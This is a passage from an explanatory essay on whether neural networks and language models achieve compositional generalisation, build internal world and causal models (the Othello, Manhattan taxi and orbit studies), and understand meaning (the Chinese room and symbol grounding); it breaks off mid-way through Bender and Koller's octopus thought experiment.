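Accuracy on new combinations of "jump" rose gradually as more combinations were added to the training data, from 38.3% with eight to 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule would not need 32 examples. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes such networks as generalising in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way", as Fodor and Marcus had conjectured.

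The "jump" test was somewhat unfair, as Lake and Baroni partly acknowledged. An English speaker already knows that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, but the network had no evidence of this. The test is also narrow. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions.

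### Practice at combining

Six years later, the same two researchers got a standard network to pass the "jump" test, mainly by changing how they trained it. The network was a small transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained it on 100,000 small problems, each with its own randomly generated rules. Each problem included a few examples and required the network to handle new combinations. Because the meanings of the words kept changing, memorizing them didn't help, and the network could reduce its error only by getting better at working out rules from the examples.

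Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people on a new problem that used made-up words. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "kiki" swapped whatever came before it with whatever came after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green. People had to infer these meanings from 14 examples, and 80.7% of their answers were right. The network's answers, sampled according to its probabilities, were right 82.4% of the time.

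The closeness of these two figures is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers mixed typical human errors into the network's training, at roughly the human rate, so that it would make human-like mistakes. A better measure of its ability is its accuracy when it always gave its most probable answer, which was 100% in the best of ten runs.

On SCAN's "jump" test, similar training cut a transformer's error rate to 0.22%, from 99.27% with ordinary training. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore wrong if they thought an ordinary network could not be systematic, although they were right that the design does not guarantee it. The network still failed on every SCAN command that required a longer sequence of actions than those in training, and on every kind of sentence structure it had not practised. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice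 problems, even if the combination is new. They also suggested that children may become systematic partly through practice.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Long combinations became the main issue again in 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that reason at length before answering, using puzzles whose size they could vary while the rules stayed the same. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8.

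On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but its accuracy fell to around zero at about 8. Other reasoning models also collapsed on all four puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

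Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiments. One puzzle, which involved getting pairs of actors and agents across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition, under which a boat that holds k people is enough for N pairs only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple group had marked models wrong for not solving the impossible cases. It later dropped those cases, but the models had already begun to fail with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

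Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, while one for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The limit explains failures above 12 disks, which the Apple group also removed, but not failures at 8 disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models were stopping early to keep their answers short, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early does not explain illegal moves, and in the Apple tests with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40.

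Several models did very well, though in only a few trials, when Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They evidently had the rule in some form. However, this program is a standard textbook exercise, so their success is weak evidence that they could have worked out the rule themselves.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Fodor and Pylyshyn faced a similar problem about people. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is a grammatical English sentence, but hardly anyone can follow it. Their opponents took this as evidence that people do not have rules for nesting one clause in another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have the rules but run out of memory, which is why more time or a pencil and paper helps.

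If that defence works for people, errors on long puzzles do not show that a model lacks the rule. A system can have the ability to combine parts in new ways without doing so reliably. But the comparison does not entirely favour the models, because written reasoning already gives them the equivalent of pencil and paper.

Small errors also accumulate. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all T moves right is pᵀ.

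| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Accuracy can therefore fall steeply without any change in skill at each move. But this does not fully explain the Apple results. If "nearly perfect" with 5 disks means 95%, the same accuracy per move would give about 66% with 8 disks. The models scored close to zero, so their error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

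Sinha, Arun and colleagues found such a rise in a task that required no planning (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but within 15 steps more than half of its runs contained an error. The models' own mistakes were partly to blame. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors on later steps. A model that has learned to continue a text plausibly may continue one full of errors with more errors. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

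The researchers then asked reasoning models for the total of many words at once, and recorded the longest list each handled with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Claude on about 99.95%, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues argued that the Apple group had mistaken failures to carry out a plan for failures to reason. Models did no better when they were given the procedure, which supports Sinha and colleagues, because the procedure should have helped if the difficulty was finding it. The river puzzle with three pairs supports the Apple group, because its 11 moves leave little room for errors to accumulate.

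### Long procedures in 2026

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models with publicly available weights to carry out arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. A five-step procedure might start with 6 and 2, add them to get 8, subtract 2 to get 6, divide by 2 to get 3, multiply by the earlier 8 to get 24, and subtract the earlier 6 to get 18. Average accuracy was 63% with 5 steps and 20% with 95. It fell by a further 24 percentage points when steps referred to results from up to seven steps back. The averages include some very small models, and two of the 15 did badly at every length, so the figures understate what the best systems can do. But many failures involved skipped steps or missing answers, which bad arithmetic alone would not explain.

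Stronger models have a related weakness. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that models, including Claude Opus 5, make substantially more errors when one prompt contains several tasks, even if they can reliably solve each task alone. The models wrote much less reasoning per task than when they were given the task alone, although they had room for more, and performance fell most on the tasks that needed the longest solutions. The Apple group had also seen models cut their reasoning short. In both cases, some of the errors may come from how the models allocate effort rather than from an inability to combine steps.

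One way to handle long tasks is to have an ordinary program keep track of how the parts fit together. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write code to split it and send each piece to a fresh copy of itself. If the task is to classify thousands of questions, each copy receives only a short list, however long the whole text is. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the model without the software improved much less.

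Fodor and Pylyshyn noted in 1988 that memory can be added to a conventional computer without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. The software gives a network this advantage of conventional computers. It also fits their theory that a symbol system, here the program, should hold the parts together. But the network writes the program, so it still has to find a sensible way to divide the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a method learned on one subject could transfer to another if both tasks could be divided in a similar way. They did not show that the system could find a suitable division for a task unlike any it had practised.

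## Learning how the world works

Anyone who knows the words can understand "Put the bowling ball on the glass shelf", even if they have never heard the sentence before. Recognizing that it is a bad idea also requires knowing that heavy objects can break thin glass. Lake and colleagues thought that the neural networks of 2016 lacked this kind of knowledge. They argued that a machine with human-like understanding would need causal models, which are internal representations of how one thing causes another. They put the most emphasis on physical objects and other people's minds, two subjects that children begin to grasp before they can talk.

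### What infants expect

Psychologists learn what babies expect mainly by timing how long they look at things, because babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Lake and colleagues cite evidence that two-month-olds already expect objects to keep existing, move along smooth paths, hold together and not pass through one another. At around six months, babies expect a liquid to go through a barrier that would stop a solid object. By their first birthday, they have some grasp of inertia, support, containment and collisions.

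To explain such abilities, Lake and colleagues favoured the idea that people have something like a video game's physics software in their heads. In this view, a person shown a tower of wooden blocks roughly represents the blocks' positions, weights and friction, then simulates whether the tower will fall. The same simulation can also predict what would happen if someone bumped the table, glued two blocks together or made the red ones out of lead. A pattern recogniser may need new training for each of these questions.

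"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" used PhysNet as its example of a pattern recogniser. PhysNet, a Facebook network, judged from a picture whether a tower of blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real blocks and beat them on computer-generated images, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question about towers of two to four blocks.

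Their argument about minds has the same form. Suppose A is walking towards a box and B steps in the way. B seems to be hindering A. If the box contains something dangerous and A doesn't know it, B is protecting A. If A knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. A list of visible cues would need another exception for each version, while someone who represents what A wants and believes can interpret every version.

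The evidence that infants understand social behavior is weaker than the evidence that they understand physics. Lake and colleagues cited studies in which babies of about three months distinguished between neutral characters and ones who hindered others. ManyBabies, a large project that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories, later found that somewhat older infants were no more likely to choose a helpful character than a hindering one.

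Researchers have used language models to test the claim about minds. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. The correct answer is that Sam believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman, one of the four cognitive scientists, found that GPT-3.5 got this right but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn. A year later, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with almost 2,000 people on a range of such tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at identifying false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising tactless remarks.

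### Seeing, doing and imagining

*The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl with Dana Mackenzie, explains what a causal model adds to prediction by dividing questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation tells us about another. Intervention concerns what will happen if we do something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if we had acted differently. Data that are enough to answer questions at one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next.

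An invented set of hospital records shows the difference.

| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All patients | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

At the level of association, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who did not (58% against 72%). A network trained on these records without data on severity would correctly predict a worse outcome for anyone on the drug. But the drug raised the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both severe and mild cases. Patients who took it did worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to those with severe cases.

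To find the effect of an intervention, we have to ask what would happen if everyone took the drug. Half of the patients are severe cases, so

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

Pearl's "do" means that we set the treatment ourselves instead of observing who got it. The same sum without the drug gives 60%. This calculation assumes that nothing except severity influenced both the doctors' choice and the recovery. We can't confirm that from the records. We need either knowledge of how the hospital works or an experiment that assigns the drug at random.

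Now suppose a patient with a severe case did not get the drug and did not recover, and we want to know whether the drug would have saved her. Of every 100 severe cases, 40 recover without the drug and 50 recover with it. If the drug never does harm, its 10 extra recoveries all come from the 60 who would not recover without it, so her chance was 10/60, or 17%. If the drug cures some people and harms others, her chance could have been as high as 50/60, or 83%, because all 50 who recover with it could be among those 60. Even a perfect experiment would not settle where her chance falls in this range, so we have to know how the drug works to narrow it.

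Pearl said in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to fitting curves to data, which would leave it at the level of association. This was a fair description of a network that labels photographs, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because a program that tries actions and records the results is intervening. Language models only observe text, but much of that text reports experiments and explains mechanisms, so they can pick up causal knowledge that people gained by acting.

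### Built in or learned

Botvinick, Barrett and 17 colleagues at DeepMind, including Hassabis, accepted most of what Lake and colleagues said about causal models. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), they agreed that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models, but argued that machines should learn these models themselves, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

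Botvinick and colleagues mainly argued that building knowledge into models by hand does not scale. Physics and psychology are unusually easy to build in because whole sciences have already described them. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cooking or ice skating. They also questioned whether the model that learned handwritten characters from one example really needed so little data. Its designers had supplied the idea of pen strokes from their own long experience, which Botvinick and colleagues regarded as a kind of pretraining by proxy.

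Some deep learning researchers wanted to build in only very general assumptions, such as that the world consists of objects that affect one another, and leave the details to learning. A DeepMind network of this kind could predict how objects would move even when there were more of them than in its training. This partly met a challenge from Lake and colleagues, who had asked whether a network trained on balls bouncing in a box could cope with different numbers of balls and boxes of other shapes.

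Later work has mostly favoured learning. EfficientZero learned its own models of Atari games, and a 2025 study at Meta by Garrido, LeCun and colleagues found the beginnings of intuitive physics in a network trained only on videos. Using a method from psychology, they showed the network possible and impossible events and measured how far each departed from its predictions. The network's errors were larger when, for instance, an object vanished while behind a screen. Even a version trained on a single week of video did better than chance. The network had no built-in notion of an object, although its designers had made it predict an abstract summary of the missing parts of a video. Networks that predicted the pixels did little better than chance.

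### A board inside an Othello player

If learning to predict can produce a causal model, researchers should be able to find one inside a network. The best-known search used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc on the board.

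In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no board, colours or rules. It learned to predict the next move, and its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network had not memorised the games. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

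They then looked for the board inside the network with a method called probing. After each move, every layer of the network holds 512 numbers. The researchers knew the true position, so they could train a second, much smaller network, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty. On positions it had not trained on, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer. As a check, they probed a network with random weights, and the error was about 26%, which showed that the information came from training.

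A successful probe does not show that the network uses this information. To find out, the researchers changed it:

1. They took an unfinished game and chose one square, say E6, that the probe read as white.
2. They used backpropagation to find out how each of the 512 numbers affected the probe's reading. They then adjusted the numbers, leaving all the weights alone, until the probe read E6 as black.
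3. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from earlier in the game.
4. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its favourite moves with the moves that would be legal if E6 really were black.

Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have copied its answers there from any game, so it was using a representation of the board, which meets the standard for model-based understanding in this small world.

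Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers, had failed in this study, with errors above 20%, because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that simple probes worked on the same network when the labels recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is a sensible way to record the board, since the rules are the same for both players. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model of the world, because the researcher may have looked for the right information in the wrong form.

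### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and nearly all its turns were legal.

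Legal moves can be poor evidence that a program has a model of the game, though. Vafa and colleagues imagined a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

They therefore devised a stricter test, based on the fact that when two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid way to continue one is also a valid way to continue the other. A perfect map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random mistakes could not account for this, because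 true routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

The weakness appeared when rides included detours. Replacing 1% of turns with a random legal turn cut the share of valid rides from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings still completed 97% of its rides when half the turns were random.

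Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-wandering network. They averaged the network's internal numbers over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. They could then "teleport" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another. In 93% of 200 trials, the network's next move was correct for the new location. This happened in 8% of trials when they used the pattern of a random intersection instead, and never when they left the internal numbers unchanged.

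According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network made mistakes because it lost track of its location. It had to represent about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlapped. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current location grew weak, and the pattern for another intersection could become stronger. The network then made a turn that would have been legal at that other intersection.

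This explanation is only partial. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct location, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the score on Vafa and colleagues' stricter test rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Beckmann and colleagues reply that this test penalises the network for losing its place later in the ride. But their results for the network trained on shortest routes support the sceptics. They could reliably read the taxi's location from that network at only 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the network trained on random wanderings.

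So the network that produced the best routes had the least accurate map. The results for Othello were similar, as a network trained on random games passed the tests of Vafa and colleagues, while one trained on championship games failed them. Good players reach only a small share of the possible board positions, and efficient drivers take only a small share of the possible routes, so a network can predict their moves well without representing the rest.

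### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides, falling stones and moon rockets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

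Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated series of planetary positions, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new ones. They then trained it a little further, on examples of the force acting on planets, and studied how it generalized from them. The network did badly, though a learner that already represented masses and distances should have found the task easy. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers, they got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

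The format of the data may have been at fault. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Before training, the network treated bins 3,500 and 3,501 as no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that it would learn to recover from its own errors.

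What it then learned depended on how much of the orbit it could see. With the last 100 positions, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With just the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

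A dropped stone has fallen 0 metres at the start and 5 metres after one second. Gravity accelerates it by 10 metres per second each second, so after two seconds it will have fallen 2 × 5 − 0 + 10 = 20 metres. A planet's acceleration comes from the sun's pull, so a network that is given only two of the planet's positions has to calculate something equivalent to that force to predict the next one.

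This problem was much easier than the one in the earlier study. The sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. The researchers also chose the limit of two positions because they already knew Newton's laws. They used probes to find the force but didn't check whether the network could apply it to a new task, which the earlier network had failed to do.

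The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions than the one that calculated forces, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Botvinick and colleagues had argued that a model is valuable for being useful, not for being true in every detail, and by that standard the network learned the right thing. But an ellipse doesn't help work out the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway through its flight. Training on prediction favours a model that is good enough for the data, which may not be one that can answer other questions.

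### Looking inside larger models

Large language models are harder to study because nobody has a complete list of what they ought to represent, but researchers can still test particular pieces of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal pattern for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model was using an intermediate fact, much as the Othello network used its board. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

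Newer tools translate such patterns into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in the numbers at a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the result to name the concepts that the layer represents. In their preliminary tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

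In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks and now concentrated on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of what goes wrong. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers can show that a large model has and uses a particular representation, but they cannot yet say how much of its behaviour depends on coherent models of the world and how much on separate rules of thumb.

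### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun thinks text is the wrong place to look for such models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun left Meta after 12 years leading its AI research and raised about $1 billion for a new company, AMI. It aims to build AI that understands the physical world as a child or an animal does.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which he repeated in an interview, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

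| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Sight | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | 115 terabytes |

LeCun estimates that the text used to train a large language model and the visual data a small child has taken in each amount to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

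The arithmetic is correct, but bytes measure the size of data, not how much anyone can learn from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. The sentence "Glass breaks if you drop it" takes up 27 bytes, an amount the optic nerves deliver in about 14 millionths of a second. The two totals are also roughly equal, so the amount of data cannot explain why the child knows more about cups and stairs while the model knows more about calculus.

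People blind from birth provide a more direct test. They miss nearly all of LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data but reason as well as anyone else, so intelligence does not require that much visual data. This does not show that text is enough, because blind children still learn by touching, hearing and moving about.

LeCun's better argument, which does not depend on the totals, is that text may leave out much of what a child knows about space, objects and causes, because people seldom write down what everyone can see. But leading models now also train on images and video, so a conclusion about text alone no longer applies to them. His remaining disagreement with other companies is about method. He wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, because the exact movement of every leaf on a tree is unpredictable and unimportant. In the Meta study of impossible events,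 the network that predicted summaries did much better than those that predicted pixels, which supports his approach.

Children also learn by acting. A child who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is running experiments, which belong to Pearl's second level. A network learning only from video cannot choose what happens next, but one controlling a robot can.

### From words to actions

What a language model learns from text can also help a robot. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google connected a language model to a robot that already had several hundred simple skills, such as picking up a sponge. When someone asked for help with a spilled drink, the language model drew on its knowledge that a sponge helps with a spill to score how useful each skill would be as the next step. Other networks had learned from practice, through reinforcement learning,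 to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest result. Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it planned a correct series of steps for 84% and successfully carried out 74%.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, introduced in 2025, connect the two sides of LeCun's comparison more closely. They start from Gemini, which is trained on text, images and video, and then learn from demonstrations on robots to produce a robot's movements directly. With extra training on particular tasks, the first version could fold an origami fox and pack a lunch box.

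## Whether a system trained on text can grasp meaning

Some philosophers and linguists think a language model trained only on text cannot know what "sponge" means, however well it uses the word. Unlike a robot that picks up a sponge, the model has encountered only the word. Their claim concerns semantic understanding, which is whether words mean anything to the system itself. High test scores cannot directly refute this claim, because its proponents hold that giving right answers is not enough for understanding.

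### The Chinese room

The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to work by Roger Schank at Yale. Schank's programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but a program with a description of what usually happens in restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

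Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass out of the room. He does not know that the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, or that he is passing out answers. If the instructions are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not know what any of the symbols mean.

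The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, which in simplified form are:

1. If running the right program is enough to understand Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the right program is not enough to understand Chinese.

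Searle later gave a more general version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". He argued that programs operate on the shapes of symbols (syntax), that minds have thoughts about things (semantics), and that syntax is not enough to produce semantics. He concluded that no program is enough to produce a mind.

Searle's argument allows that machines can think. He considered the brain a machine, and thought that other materials might have the same power to produce understanding. He denied only that a program could supply that power by itself. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, less well in French and even less well in German, but he put the computer's understanding at zero.

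In 2011 Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by searching a large body of text and scoring possible answers. Warthen, in *Just FYI*, quotes the headline of Searle's *Wall Street Journal* article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" Searle again imagined himself in the room, with Watson's database as the boxes of symbols and its program as the instruction book. His objection did not depend on mistakes like Watson's famous answer of "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities".

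Other critics cared more about what Watson could do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Discover magazine that Watson would not have humanlike intelligence even if IBM scaled it up. David Ferrucci, who led the project, did not claim otherwise and said he had simply set out to solve a task.

### Who or what would understand

The most common answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that he is only one part of the room, much like the processor in a computer. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works. The second premise would then be false, because the room runs the program and Searle only helps.

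Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, but he still would not know which symbol meant "hamburger".

Some philosophers think this answer overlooks the possibility that running the program creates a second mind. David Cole asked what would happen if people outside put personal questions to the room in Chinese, such as how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. The answers would come from the program and its data. They would not be about Searle, and might describe someone with different memories and opinions. On this view, if anything understands Chinese here, it is the second mind, which Searle's work keeps going although he does not share its thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. Its defenders deny the first premise, because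 they think the thing that understands need not be the thing that runs the program.

Searle thought such replies were circular. The only reason to believe in a second mind is that the Chinese answers are good, and he was disputing whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He was right about the circularity, but his own argument has a similar gap. His report that he doesn't understand Chinese is evidence against a second mind only if we assume that he would be aware of it.

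The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like playing chess or more like fire. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. Someone could follow its instructions and win without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves. It seems natural to say that the person and the instructions together really play chess, because playing chess only requires making suitable moves. Searle instead compared understanding to a fire, and a computer simulation of a fire does not burn anything. Searle's Chinese room argument does not settle which comparison is right.

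The story may also mislead us about scale. GPT-3 needs about two arithmetic operations for each of its 175 billion weights to produce one token, which would take a person doing one operation a second about 11,000 years. We picture a man shuffling cards for an afternoon, which is a poor guide to what a process of that size could produce.

Philosophers are no longer the only people who have to decide whether an ability belongs to a model or to the larger system it is part of. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that prepares the model's prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of its progress. With a harness, models solved nearly all the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and it would be odd to credit the model or the harness alone.

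### Connecting symbols with things

According to the robot reply, Searle's room doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world. If we put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, and its symbols would then mean something. People who make this reply agree with Searle that a program is not enough by itself.

Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he does not know this. He follows the same rules and understands as little as before. He is right about that, but it shows only that he does not know where the symbols come from. People can see even though the cells in the brain's visual areas do not know that their signals come from the eyes.

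The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle against the systems reply but thought that giving a system senses would make a difference. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner could keep looking up words for ever without finding out what any of them stands for.

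Harnad proposed connecting a limited number of basic words directly to the world. A system would learn to pick out horses and stripes by sight. If it then read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise the first zebra it saw. Most words could get their meaning from definitions like this one, as long as the definitions eventually led back to words the system could apply using its senses.

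If Harnad is right, training on text alone should leave gaps, and researchers have found some. One is GPT-3.5's mistake about Sam and the transparent bag of popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 follow-up in which Pi and colleagues added a few words explaining that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. Many of the errors on such problems then disappeared. Without that explanation, the models had apparently failed to connect "transparent" with seeing.

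Patel and Pavlick tested how much grounding a text model would need in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They used text characters to draw a small grid with an object in it, showed a model which positions counted as "left", and then asked about "right". Small models did badly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply related words that had not been demonstrated. It had learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so learning what one direction meant in the grid helped it work out the others. The grid was itself made of text, so this is not grounding in Harnad's sense, but it suggests that a model with sight might need few examples to connect its words with things.

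### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to training itself. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it excels at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

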